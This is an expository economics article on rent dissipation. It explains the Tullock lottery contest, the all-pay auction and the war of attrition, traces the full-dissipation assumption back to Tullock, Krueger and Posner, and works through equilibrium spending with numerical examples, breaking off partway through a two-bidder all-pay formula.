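# How much of a contested prize rivals spend on winning it: rent dissipation in Tullock contests, all-pay auctions and wars of attrition

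## What rent dissipation measures

Rent dissipation is the loss of a prize's value in the competition to win it. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100 to either of them, and each spends 40. Neither gets the money back, so the winner ends up 60 ahead and the loser 40 behind. Together they have spent 80 to win 100, which leaves them only 20 better off. Four fifths of the prize's value has been lost to the competition.

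The dissipation rate is total spending by all rivals, winners and losers, divided by the value of the prize. Here it is 80%. If each rival spent 50, the rate would be 100%, which economists call full dissipation, and the rivals as a group would gain nothing. At 60 each, it would be 120%. This is overdissipation, where total spending exceeds the value of the prize, and the pair would have been better off without the prize. Even then the winner gains 40, so the winner's gain alone tells us very little about the rate.

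In this literature, a rent is how much more the winner gets with a prize than without it. If a trader earns 130 with a scarce import licence and would have earned 30 in other work, the rent is 100. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, use the word more narrowly, for a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide and whose main source is government. The mathematics is the same for both meanings and requires only a prize, V, measured in the same unit as the spending. If the losers get nothing, the rent equals the prize.

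*The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) gives lawsuits, wars, lobbying over a law, patents and bids to host the Olympic Games as examples of contests. Contests differ mainly in their contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's spending into each rival's chance of winning. In Corchón's opening example, an election, a party's chance of taking office equals its share of all the advertising, so a party that pays for 60 of every 100 advertisements has a 60% chance of winning.

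### Three contests, and what equilibrium means in them

Corchón's election is a lottery contest, in which a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. It is a special case of a rule that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. The rule raises each rival's spending to the power r, called the decisiveness of the contest. The higher r is, the more likely the bigger spender is to win. In a lottery contest, r is 1.

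In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins for certain, and every bidder, including the losers, pays its own bid.

A war of attrition is a contest of endurance, such as two shops selling below cost until one closes. Each rival keeps spending for as long as it stays in, and the last one left wins. How much the winner spends therefore depends on when the others give up.

To predict spending in any of these, theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each rival, such that no rival could do better by changing only its own plan. If the contest is a lottery, the opening example is not an equilibrium. When both rivals spend 40, each has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is 50 minus 40, or 10. A rival that cuts its spending to 20 while the other stays at 40 still wins one time in three, and its expected gain rises to about 13.

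Some contests have no equilibrium in which each rival bids a fixed sum. Suppose the same two rivals compete in an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, and one is known to bid 40. The other bids 41, the first responds with 42, and so on until the bids approach 100 and one rival does better by dropping out. The remaining rival then needs only a token bid, which gives the one who left a reason to return. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that the contest still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each rival chooses its bid at random with fixed probabilities. Neither can plan to bid just above the other, because neither knows what the other will bid. With two rivals and a prize of 100, each draws its bid from between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely.

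Rivals may well spend more than they would in equilibrium. This is called overbidding, and it is easy to confuse with overdissipation, which means spending more in total than the prize is worth. If the equilibrium total for a prize of 100 is 50 and the rivals spend 80, they have overbid but not overdissipated, because their total spending is still less than the value of the prize.

### Where the full-dissipation assumption came from

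Economists in the middle of the twentieth century measured the harm from a monopoly by the sales that its high price prevented, because customers who went without lost something that nobody else gained. Textbooks left out the extra money paid by customers who still bought, treating it as a transfer to the monopolist. Measured this way, the harm was tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls an estimate of 0.07% of national product for monopoly in the United States, from a study that Arnold Harberger published in 1954. Economists had been denouncing monopoly for decades and found this hard to accept. Harvey Leibenstein suggested in 1966 that firms sheltered from competition let their costs drift upwards. Tullock doubted this because the owner of such a firm would still want to make money.

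Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) started from economists' small estimates of the harm done by monopoly. He explained them by arguing that the monopolist had already paid for its position. His later essay gives a short example. A firm that can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to drive out its competitors will spend the $99. Its books then show a profit of $1, and an economist who reads them concludes that monopoly does hardly any damage. Theft works the same way. The stolen goods only change hands, but thieves use time and tools to steal, and householders spend money to stop them. Three journals rejected the 1967 paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one because its editor thought the ideas were already well known.

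Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently and named it rent seeking. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), she described how firms in India and Turkey competed for import licences. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to a factory's capacity, owners built capacity they did not need. Where every applicant got a proportional share, too many small importers entered the business. Where officials decided case by case, businessmen travelled to the capital or gave jobs to the officials' relatives.

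In Krueger's model, people leave farming to seek an import licence until the average earnings of everyone who tries, successful or not, fall to the farm wage. Suppose the farm wage is 1 and ten licensed importers can earn 3 each, or 30 in total. People keep joining until thirty are competing for that 30. Ten of them import, and the other twenty have given up farm work for nothing. The rent is what the ten importers earn above the farm wage, 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, and the lost farm output is 20 workers at a wage of 1, which is also 20. In general, the value of the rents equals the farm wage times the number of people who sought a licence but did no importing, so an economist who knows the size of the rents also knows the loss. This measure somewhat overstates the lost output if farm wages would rise as workers left and fall as they returned. Krueger estimated rents of all kinds at 7.3% of India's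 national income in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

Posner's working paper *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), published as a journal article the next year, explicitly assumes that anyone may try to become a monopolist, so firms keep spending on the attempt until the expected profit from it is zero. It also assumes that the inputs they use have a constant cost. In Posner's version, Harberger's figures imply a loss of at most 0.1% of national product from prevented sales, and counting monopoly profits as a further loss raises the total to about 3.4%. Posner distrusted the higher figure because Harberger had identified monopolies by their unusually high profits, which are a poor guide if competition for a monopoly uses up its profits. Posner used price increases in regulated industries such as airlines and trucking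 to estimate roughly that regulation cost the United States 1.7% of national product.

In all three authors' accounts, "$1 is spent to capture $1", as Higgins, Shughart and Tollison put it in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*. Hillman and Samet point out that assuming full dissipation removes the need for records of who spent what, which are hard to obtain. But Krueger's 7.3% is an estimate of what the licences and other favours were worth, and it is an estimate of waste only if we accept that people competed for them without restriction. She conceded that the degree of competition was difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe. Hillman and Samet explain that competition might be limited because connections, special knowledge or an existing place in the bureaucracy can keep out all but a few rivals.

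Tullock's 1980 paper modelled the contest itself, so that total spending could be calculated from the contest success function and the number of rivals. According to Hillman and Ursprung's *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (2016), the dissipation rate in his model rises with the number of rivals and with the advantage that function gives to larger outlays. When there are few rivals and the outcome depends heavily on luck, total spending falls well short of the prize's value.

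### Expected and realised spending

In Posner's example, ten firms with equal chances compete for a monopoly worth $1 million. Each spends $100,000, so dissipation is full. An investigator who counted only the winner's spending would measure dissipation at 10%. Posner thought the cost of obtaining monopolies had largely escaped notice because most of it goes into failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications for bank charters, which few people look for.

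In that example the total is $1 million whoever wins, so only the division of gains and losses is uncertain. When rivals use mixed strategies, the total varies too. If two bidders in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 100 each draw a bid at random from between 0 and 100, they spend 100 between them on average, but in half of such auctions they spend more than the prize is worth. Overdissipation can therefore occur in a single contest even when the bidders are rational.

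Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that there is no overdissipation on average in any equilibrium of Tullock's contest between two rivals, whatever the exponent. A rival can always spend nothing, so neither has an expected loss in equilibrium. Their combined expected gain is the prize minus their expected total spending. Since that gain cannot be negative, expected spending cannot exceed the prize. If average total spending does exceed the prize over a long run of contests, that is evidence that the bidders are not behaving as the model describes.

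### Waste and transfer

The dissipation rate measures how much the rivals give up, regardless of where the money goes. If the two rivals in the opening example spend their 80 on travel and on paperwork that has no other use, labour and materials worth 80 have produced nothing. If they pay the 80 to the contest's organiser instead, the organiser gains exactly what they lose. The dissipation rate is 80% in both cases.

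The American broadcasting regulator awarded television licences to the applicant who made the best case at a formal hearing, and all the competing applicants paid for lawyers and preparation. Posner argued that an auction would replace much of this spending with a payment to the government. But he cautioned that applicants would also spend real resources on rigging the auction, up to the price they hoped to avoid paying, unless the penalties were severe.

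Neither Posner nor Krueger treated a bribe as a pure transfer, because people compete for the posts that attract bribes. Krueger describes candidates who take degrees to qualify for government service and then sit unemployed while they wait for an appointment. The bribe itself uses up no resources, but the prospect of receiving it leads people to spend years on study and idleness that they would otherwise have spent on something else. The share of the bribe's value lost this way depends on how open the competition for posts is.

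Real spending can also overstate the waste. Airlines that could not compete on fares competed on service, and Posner grants that passengers got some benefit from it, though less than it cost. If contestants bid up the price of a specialised input, such as lobbyists with the right contacts, part of the spending is extra income for the lobbyists and not a loss to society. A dissipation rate is best read as an upper limit on the waste at that stage of the contest. It equals the waste when everything the rivals buy had an equally valuable use elsewhere and benefits nobody when used in the contest.

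### A share of the prize and a share of what an agent owns

Rivals can dissipate the whole prize and still keep most of what they own, because the dissipation rate compares their total spending with the prize, which may be small relative to their resources. The resource share is one agent's contest spending divided by everything that agent has to spend. Suppose two rivals own 1,000 each and spend 50 each competing for a prize worth 100. The dissipation rate is 100%, but each rival's resource share is 5%. If they owned 100 each, the same spending would leave the dissipation rate at 100% and raise each resource share to 50%.

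Krueger's figure for India combines the two measures. The rents were worth 14.6 billion rupees in an economy with an income of 201 billion, and she assumed a dissipation rate of 100%, so the loss came to 7.3% of national income. If rivals had spent only half the value of the rents competing for them, the same licences and controls would have cost India a little under 4%.

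## Lottery contests: why rivals spend only part of the prize

In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), Tullock calculated how much rivals would spend instead of assuming full dissipation. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, recall his complaint that full dissipation could "explain too much", since in some of his examples the rivals appeared to have spent far less than the prize was worth.

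Suppose n rivals spend x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Under Tullock's rule, rival i wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

and if nobody spends anything, all have the same chance. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, it wins 67% of the time when r is 1, 80% when r is 2 and 89% when r is 3. At r = 0 spending makes no difference, and as r grows without limit the rule turns into the all-pay auction.

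### The equilibrium when r is 1

Consider one rival in a lottery contest for a prize V. If it spends x and the others spend S between them, its expected gain is

xV / (x + S) − x

To find the best x, differentiate this with respect to x and set the result to zero, which gives

SV / (x + S)² = 1

The left side is what one more unit of spending adds to the rival's expected winnings, and the right side is what that unit costs. The left side falls as x rises, so the rival should spend until the two sides are equal.

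If all n rivals are identical and spend the same amount, then S = (n − 1)x and x + S = nx. Substituting these gives (n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, and therefore

- each rival spends x = (n − 1)V / n²
- total spending is nx = (n − 1)V / n
- each rival's expected profit is V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n²

The dissipation rate is (n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100 the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each | Profit of the group |
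|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Two rivals for a prize of 100 stop at 25 each because every further unit improves the odds by less, and beyond 25 the improvement is worth less than it costs. Suppose one of them has spent 25. If the other spends 5, it has a one-in-six chance of winning, worth 16.7. Going from 5 to 10 adds 11.9 to its expected winnings. Going from 20 to 25 adds 5.6, slightly more than the 5 it costs, but going from 25 to 30 would add only 4.5. The rival therefore stops at 25, although it would still expect a profit at any spending below 75. Its profit comes mostly from the early units, which add much more to its expected winnings than they cost.

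Krueger's licence seekers kept entering until the average return from trying fell to what they gave up. A rival in a lottery contest instead stops spending when another unit would return less than it costs. Its average return is still higher than the return on its last unit at that point, so it makes a profit.

More rivals bring the total closer to the value of the prize, even though each one spends less. In a raffle with tickets priced at 1, each extra ticket lowers the chance of every ticket already sold, including those the buyer already holds. Someone who holds half the tickets bears half of that loss, while someone who holds a tenth bears only a tenth and has less reason to hold back. Cornes and Hartley use this to solve for total spending. In a lottery contest with total spending X and a prize worth V, each rival's best share of the total is 1 − X/V, and the shares must add up to 1.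 When the prize is 100 and the total is 50, each rival's best share is half, which works for two rivals but not for three. With three, the total has to rise to 66.7, where each rival's best share is a third.

The method also shows that there is only one equilibrium. The share each rival wants falls as the total rises, so the shares can add up to 1 at only one total. Cornes and Hartley prove this for every contest of this kind in which extra spending has constant or diminishing effect. Szidarovszky and Okuguchi had proved it earlier using a different method.

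The first few rivals account for most of the rise in total spending. When the prize is worth 100, a single contender needs to spend almost nothing, a second brings the total to 50, and an eleventh adds less than 1 to the 90 that ten spend.

### Raising the decisiveness

The same steps work for other values of r. Each rival now gains r(n − 1)V/(n²x) from its last unit when all spend x, so each spends r(n − 1)V/n² and the total is

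r(n − 1)V / n

With two rivals and a prize of 100, total spending is 25 when r is 0.5, 50 when r is 1, 75 when r is 1.5 and 100 when r is 2. In a more decisive contest, an extra unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by more, so both rivals spend more.

At r = 3, however, the formula gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total. Each rival has an even chance of winning 100, so each expects to lose 25. Either could do better by spending nothing, so this cannot be an equilibrium. In general, each rival's expected profit under the formula is V(n − r(n − 1))/n², which is negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten.

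The calculus fails here because it finds a local peak in the payoff, and a very different bid may do better. When r is above 1, a small outlay gives almost no chance of winning. Suppose the prize is 100, r is 3 and the opponent spends 75. A rival that spends 10 wins about once in 400 contests and loses nearly 10 on average. If it spends 50, it wins 23% of the time and loses 27 on average. At 75 its average loss is 25, and above 75 the loss grows again. So 75 is the best of the larger bids, but it is still worse than staying out.

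Tullock instead took high values of r in the formula to mean that rivals could spend more than the prize in equilibrium. Baye and colleagues list five of his publications between 1980 and 1989 that give this possibility considerable attention. In 1984 he acknowledged that the result might come from a failure of the second-order conditions, which distinguish a peak in a rival's expected payoff from a trough. Baye and colleagues point out that these conditions never fail with two rivals. The solution fails because the expected payoff at the peak is negative. Cornes and Hartley confirm that expected spending cannot exceed the prize in equilibrium with more than two rivals either.

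Millner and Pratt repeated the mistake in a 1989 experiment, where they tested their subjects' spending against a predicted dissipation rate of 150% for r = 3. Baye and colleagues calculate that the prediction should have been between 97.5% and 100%.

The result that rivals' expected total spending cannot exceed the value of the prize depends on each rival trying to maximise its own gain. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* considers small populations in which survival depends on doing better than the others, and there the result no longer holds. A player in such a population can benefit from spending that loses it money if its rivals lose more.

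### What replaces the formula

With three or more rivals and r between n/(n − 1) and 2, some of them can stay out. For example, suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 100 and r = 1.6. Under the formula, each would spend 35.6 and lose 2.2 on average. If instead two spend 40 each and the third spends nothing, the two active rivals each expect a profit of 10 and have no reason to change. The third has no reason to enter, because against two opponents spending 40 each it would lose on average whatever amount it spent. Total spending is 80, the same as in a contest with only two rivals.

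An active rival must win often enough to cover its outlay, which limits how many can take part. When r is above 1, no more than r/(r − 1) rivals can spend fixed positive sums in equilibrium, so the limit is six at r = 1.2 and two at r = 1.6. Adding contenders beyond the limit need not raise total spending. Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A general analysis of rent-seeking games*, characterised all the equilibria in which rivals spend fixed sums. They stressed the shape of the reaction curve, which shows a rival's best outlay for each amount the others might spend. When r is above 1, this curve drops suddenly to zero once the others spend enough.

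Identical rivals have no obvious way to decide who stays out. Cornes and Hartley restrict their analysis to contests without increasing returns partly because of this coordination problem. When returns are increasing and rivals differ, economists know very little about when an equilibrium exists, according to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024).

When r is above 2, even two rivals cannot settle on fixed sums, so they use mixed strategies, as in the all-pay auction. Baye and colleagues solve a small example with r = 3, a prize of 3 and bids in whole units. Each rival bids nothing with probability 1/7, bids 1 with probability 3/7 and bids 2 with probability 3/7. Against an opponent who does this, all three bids have the same expected gain, 3/14, so neither rival can do better by changing strategy. Together they spend 18/7 on average, or 86% of the prize. Both bid 2 in 9 contests out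 of 49, and their total spending of 4 then exceeds the prize.

The rivals keep a small profit in this example because they must bid in whole units. If the prize is worth Q of the smallest units a rival can bid, Baye and colleagues show that the dissipation rate in a symmetric equilibrium is at least 1 − 2/Q. With 80 units, this lower bound is 97.5%. When rivals can bid any amount, expected dissipation is complete. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found an equilibrium with complete dissipation for a much wider class of success functions and for two or more rivals, provided that a rival's chance of winning responds suitably to its effort.

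For two rivals, expected total spending rises linearly with r until it equals the value of the prize at r = 2, and stays there. Raising r further changes only how the bids vary. Bidders in an all-pay auction spread their bids evenly, but Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, showed that for finite r above 2, rivals in a symmetric equilibrium choose only from separate amounts with gaps between them. There are infinitely many of these amounts, and they get closer together towards zero. A bid in one of the gaps, which Ewerhart calls half-hearted, earns less than the bids the rivals actually use. In Ewerhart's numerical results, the rivals' actual spending exceeds the prize more often than in the all-pay auction for some values of r.

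### Costs that rise faster than effort

So far each unit of effort has cost the same. Later units often cost more, as when a legal team already has its best people on a case and must take others off profitable work. Economists measure how quickly cost rises with effort using an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If cost grows with the square of effort, its elasticity is 2. In Tullock's rule, effort x has an impact of xʳ, and the elasticity of that impact is r.

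The two elasticities combine simply. Suppose effort e costs e², so a rival that spends an amount y gets effort of √y. Its impact is then (√y)ʳ, which equals y to the power r/2. Measured in money, the contest is an ordinary Tullock contest with half the decisiveness. More generally, if the elasticity of cost is k, total spending is

(r/k) × (n − 1)V / n

as long as r/k is within the limit for n rivals. With r = 1 and k = 2, two rivals competing for 100 spend 25 in total instead of 50, and ten spend 45 instead of 90. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, derive the same division by the cost elasticity for r = 1. Their result also covers cost curves whose elasticity varies, in which case the value at the equilibrium level of effort is the one that matters.

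As the number of rivals grows, (n − 1)/n approaches 1 and the dissipation rate approaches r/k, the elasticity of impact divided by the elasticity of cost. Lahkar and Sultana (2023), in *Rent Dissipation in Large Population Tullock Contests*, reach the same ratio for contests that cannot be solved exactly because the impact and cost functions are curved and differ between rivals. They approximate such a contest by one with a very large population, whose equilibrium they can calculate. Lahkar (2024) extends the approach to contests in which the odds depend on the difference between two rivals' efforts rather than their ratio.

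Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, object that the success functions in these large-population models can take values above 1, which makes them hard to interpret as probabilities or shares of a prize. The objection matters less when the rivals are identical, because the ordinary formula for n rivals leads to the same ratio without such a function. For unequal rivals, the result depends on how accurate the approximation is.

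Each rival in a large contest spends very little, so the dissipation rate depends on the elasticity of impact at tiny outlays. Cornes and Hartley give an example in which the impact of spending x is (x + b)ʳ − bʳ, with r below 1. If b is zero, this is Tullock's rule, and with r = 0.5 the dissipation rate in a large contest approaches 50%. If b is above zero, however small, the rate approaches 100%, because the curve is almost straight near zero and the contest behaves like a lottery. The two curves might look the same at ordinary levels of spending.

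Even where the dissipation rate is low, the rivals may not keep the rest of the prize. With r = 0.5 and a prize of 100, a hundred rivals spend 49.5 in total and expect a profit of about 0.5 each. If entry also costs about 0.5 each, entry costs use up the other half of the prize. Cornes and Hartley show that this remains true as the cost of entry falls towards zero, because more rivals enter. In a lottery contest with a very low entry cost, nearly all of the loss is instead spending in the contest itself. In both cases free entry restores the full dissipation that Krueger and Posner assumed, provided that the entry costs are pure waste and count towards the total.

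### The missing value of r

With two rivals and constant costs, the dissipation rate is 25% if r is 0.5 and 100% if r is 2. The model gives no way to tell which rate is closer to the truth for a lobbying campaign or a lawsuit. In a raffle, r is 1 because every ticket has the same chance, but few contests outside raffles and laboratories have a written rule that sets r.

According to Baye and colleagues, the higher bidder may fail to win a political favour because the politician has other considerations or cannot compare the bids accurately. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, likewise treat r as a measure of how well the organiser can observe effort. On this view, organisers can partly choose r, raising it with better monitoring or lowering it by deliberately looking less closely. In the paper's model, organisers compete for entrants and want as much total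 effort as possible. If they can choose only r, any value of 2 or more is an equilibrium choice.

Researchers cannot estimate r from records of who won if the rivals spent equal amounts, because each then wins one time in n whatever r is. They need contests in which rivals spent different amounts, and data on the losers' spending as well as the winners'. Total spending alone does not determine r either. If two rivals spend a total of 50 on a prize of 100, r could be 1 with costs proportional to effort, or 2 with costs that grow with the square of effort. Both calculations also assume that the rivals are in equilibrium, so they cannot be used to test whether the model is right.

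Azrieli and Chambers suggest a more direct test for a different family of success functions, in which an applicant wins if its performance, which depends partly on luck, exceeds a cutoff. In their example of research grants, an investigator could later judge each proposal's quality from its impact and calculate the success rate at each level of quality. If proposals of one quality had better odds in one year than in another, proposals of every other quality should have had better odds that year too. Estimating r would require similar records, with each applicant's spending in place of quality.

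## All-pay auctions: full dissipation on average

An all-pay auction has no r to estimate, because the highest bidder always wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotions among the contests economists have modelled this way. In a lottery contest, each extra unit of spending slightly raises the spender's chance of winning. In an all-pay auction against known bids, an extra unit makes no difference to the outcome unless it takes the bidder past the highest rival bid, in which case it wins the whole prize.

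This is why two rivals who know each other's bids never settle on fixed sums. Hillman and Samet prove the same for any number of rivals. Anyone who bids less than the highest bid will lose and would do better to bid nothing, so all positive bids must be equal. But rivals who tie could each win outright by bidding slightly more, and a lone bidder could bid less and still win. If nobody bids, any rival could win with a very small bid.

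### The equilibrium with two bidders

A rival will choose at random among several bids only if they all have the same expected profit. If one bid did better than the rest, the rival would always make that bid. Let F(x) be the probability that the opponent bids x or less. When ties have no chance of occurring, a bid of x wins with probability F(x), so its expected profit is

F(x)V − x

This must be the same for every bid that the rival uses.

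Ties have zero probability because neither bidder chooses any single positive amount with positive probability. Suppose one bid exactly 40 in 10% of contests. The other would never bid 40 or just below it, since bidding slightly more than 40 would raise its chance of winning by up to 10 percentage points. The first bidder could then bid slightly less than 40 without losing more often.

The bids must also start from zero. The lowest bid in use almost always loses, so if it were 10, the bidder would lose 10 on average and would do better to stay out. A bid close to zero almost never wins and costs almost nothing, so its expected profit is zero. Since all the bids in use have the same expected profit, they must all have an expected profit of zero. This gives F(x)V − x = 0, and therefore

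F(x) = x/V

Each rival bids a random amount between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. If the prize is 100, a bid of 30 beats the opponent 30% of the time, so it wins 30 on average, which is what it costs. A bid of 80 likewise wins 80 on average. A bid above 100 is sure to win but costs more than the prize is worth.

The average bid is V/2, so the two rivals together spend V on average, which is full dissipation. In a lottery contest, the same two rivals would together keep half the prize. In an all-pay auction, if one rival kept all its bids below the value of the prize, the other could profit by outbidding it. For example, if the prize were worth 100 and one rival drew its bids from between 0 and 80, the other could bid 80, win for certain and keep 20.

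Hirshleifer and Riley had found the two-bidder solution in 1978, as Hillman and Samet acknowledge. Hillman and Samet solved the contest for any number of bidders. They showed that even two insiders in an all-pay auction together spend the full value of the prize on average, so full dissipation does not require the open competition that Krueger and Posner had assumed. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison had also obtained full dissipation, but their model needed a first stage in which rivals decided at random whether to pay to enter.

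### More than two bidders

With n bidders, a bid of x wins only if all n − 1 opponents bid less, which happens with probability F(x) to the power n − 1. Expected profit is again zero for every bid in use, so F(x)ⁿ⁻¹V = x and

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1))

The average bid is the area above this curve between 0 and V, which is V − (n − 1)V/n, or V/n. The n bidders therefore spend V in total on average, whatever n is. For a prize of 100:

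| Bidders | Median bid | Average bid | Average winning bid | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 | 33.3 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 52.6 | 100 |

Adding bidders changes how the 100 is divided among them. With ten bidders, half of all bids are below 0.2, because a middling bid is very likely to lose. Only about 7% of bids exceed 50. With very many bidders, the winner pays half of the total on average, the runner-up a quarter and the third-highest bidder an eighth. In an all-pay auction between ten firms, counting only the winner's spending would put dissipation at 53% on average, compared with 10% in Posner's example.

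Hillman and Samet add two qualifications. Rivals who dislike risk bid less, so on average they spend less in total than the prize is worth. A minimum bid also reduces total spending. Suppose the prize is 100 and every bid must be at least 10. Two rivals then each stay out with probability 10%, and in 1% of contests neither bids. If nobody receives the prize in those contests, its expected value is 99, which equals the rivals' expected spending. With a very large number of potential bidders, the chance that nobody bids rises to 10%, and both the expected value of the prize and expected spending fall to 90.

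Full dissipation can also occur when the randomness comes from search rather than, as in the all-pay auction, from the bids. In *Search Contests* (2026), each rival pays a fixed cost for every random draw, as a firm might pay to test one candidate design after another, and stops at the first draw above a chosen standard. If two rivals compete for 100 and each draw costs 1, they set a standard that only 2% of draws meet. Each then needs 50 draws on average, so their combined spending averages 100. This result holds for any distribution of draw quality, because the rivals adjust their standard until their expected profit is zero.

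### Single contests can cost more than the prize

No bidder in an all-pay auction ever bids more than the prize is worth in equilibrium, but several bids can easily add up to more. Here are three possible draws for two bidders and a prize of 100:

| Bids | Total | Winner's profit | Loser's profit | Profit of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 35 | 55 | 65 | −20 | 45 |
| 10 and 95 | 105 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
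| 60 and 70 | 130 | 30 | −60 | −30 |

With two bidders, total bids exceed the prize in half of all contests. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999) found in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that this proportion falls towards 44% as the number of bidders grows.

As the number of bidders grows, overspending becomes less frequent but larger, so the average total stays at 100. When the total exceeds the prize, it averages 133 with two bidders and about 164 in a very large contest. In very large contests, the more frequent cases in which bidders together spend well under 100 offset the overspending.

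Tullock mistakenly found that rational rivals could overspend even on average, and the result astonished him, according to a recollection that Baye and colleagues quote. When experiments with MBA students at r = 3 produced no overdissipation on average, he concluded that the students were not calculating correctly.

A few contests cannot show whether bidders are spending too much on average. With two bidders and a prize of 100, the standard deviation of their total spending is about 41, so a total of 130 in one contest is little evidence of overspending. Over 100 independent contests, the standard deviation of the average total is about 4. An average of 104 could easily be due to chance, but an average of 120 would be strong evidence that the bidders were not following the equilibrium.

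### Equilibria in which some bidders stay out

With two equal bidders, the equilibrium is unique. With three or more, there are many equilibria, and in some of them one or more bidders never take part. If two of three rivals bid as they would in a two-bidder contest, the third loses money on average with any bid between 0 and 100, so it stays out. Hillman and Samet believed that in every unequal equilibrium, some bidders always stay out and the rest all bid alike.

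Baye and colleagues showed in 1996 that there are infinitely many more equilibria, in which a bidder stays out only some of the time. In one of their examples, scaled to a prize of 100, the third bidder bids nothing half the time and more than 25 the other half. The first two also bid above 25 half the time, and otherwise choose any amount between 0 and 25 with equal probability. Above 25, all three follow the ordinary three-bidder equilibrium.

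The third bidder avoids the low range because it would lose money there on average. Suppose the first bidder bids 16. It wins if the second has bid less (a 32% chance) and the third has stayed out (a 50% chance). The combined probability is 16%, so the bid breaks even. If the third bidder bids 16, it must beat two rivals who both bid in the low range. Its chance of winning is 32% of 32%, or about 10%, so it loses almost 6 on average.

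The threshold of 25 is arbitrary, since any number from 0 to 100 gives an equilibrium. All three bidders use the same strategy when the threshold is 0, and the third never takes part when it is 100.

The choice of equilibrium changes how much each bidder spends. When all three bid alike, each spends 33.3 on average. With the threshold at 25, the first two spend 35.4 each and the third 29.2. With the threshold at 100, the first two spend 50 each and the third nothing. Expected spending totals 100 in every case, because somebody always wins the prize and every bidder's expected profit is zero. So if five firms value a licence equally, the fact that only two lobby for it is no reason to expect lower total spending. The total can differ between equilibria if one bidder values the prize more than several equal rivals do.

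### When bidders know only their own value

Bidders often do not know how much their rivals value the prize. Suppose each of n bidders knows its own value, v, and knows only that every other bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder no longer needs to randomise, because rivals who do not know its value cannot predict its bid.

Suppose all the bidders use the same rule, β(v), under which a higher value means a higher bid. A bidder with value v can choose to bid what someone with value z would bid. It then beats every rival whose value is below z. The probability that all n − 1 rivals have values below z is zⁿ⁻¹, so the expected profit is

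v zⁿ⁻¹ − β(z)

In equilibrium the bidder must do best by choosing z = v. Differentiating with respect to z and setting the result to zero at that point gives β′(v) = (n − 1)vⁿ⁻¹. A bidder that places no value on the prize bids nothing, so

β(v) = ((n − 1)/n) vⁿ

*Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a comparison of auction formats for automated traders on blockchains, explains this bid using the bid in an ordinary sealed auction, where only the winner pays. There the bidder would offer (n − 1)v/n and win with probability vⁿ⁻¹. In an all-pay auction the bidder pays even if it loses, so it bids that offer multiplied by its chance of winning.

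If there are two bidders and values run from 0 to 100, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 32. It wins 80% of the time, so its expected profit is 0.8 × 80 − 32 = 32. Raising its bid to 50 would guarantee a win but reduce its profit to 30. Cutting its bid to 18 would also reduce its expected profit to 30, because it would win only 60% of the time. A bidder with a value of 40 bids only 8.

On the original scale from 0 to 1, the average bid is (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), so expected total spending is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The winner is the bidder with the highest value, which averages n/(n + 1). Expected spending is therefore (n − 1)/n of the winner's expected value, or 50% with two bidders and 90% with ten. This equals the dissipation rate in a lottery contest for a prize of known value, but only because every value in the range is equally likely.

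With two bidders, total spending never exceeds the prize's value to the winner, but with three it can. If all three happen to value the prize at 90 on the scale from 0 to 100, each bids 48.6, expecting most rivals to have lower values, and together they spend 145.8.

In *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, Krishna and Morgan (1994) derive the bidding rule for a much wider range of cases, including those in which one bidder's high estimate makes high estimates by the others more likely, as could happen if several firms surveyed the same oil field. As long as the link between the estimates is not too strong, the bidders spend at least as much in total as they would in an ordinary sealed auction. If their values are independent, expected spending is the same in both.

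The private-value and known-value results are two ends of the same range. Ding (2026), in *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, gives a formula for two bidders that covers both. It assigns each bidder a rank p between 0 and 1, according to where its value falls in the range of possible values. If both bidders' values come from the same distribution, and Q(t) is the value at rank t, a bidder with rank p bids

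b(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt

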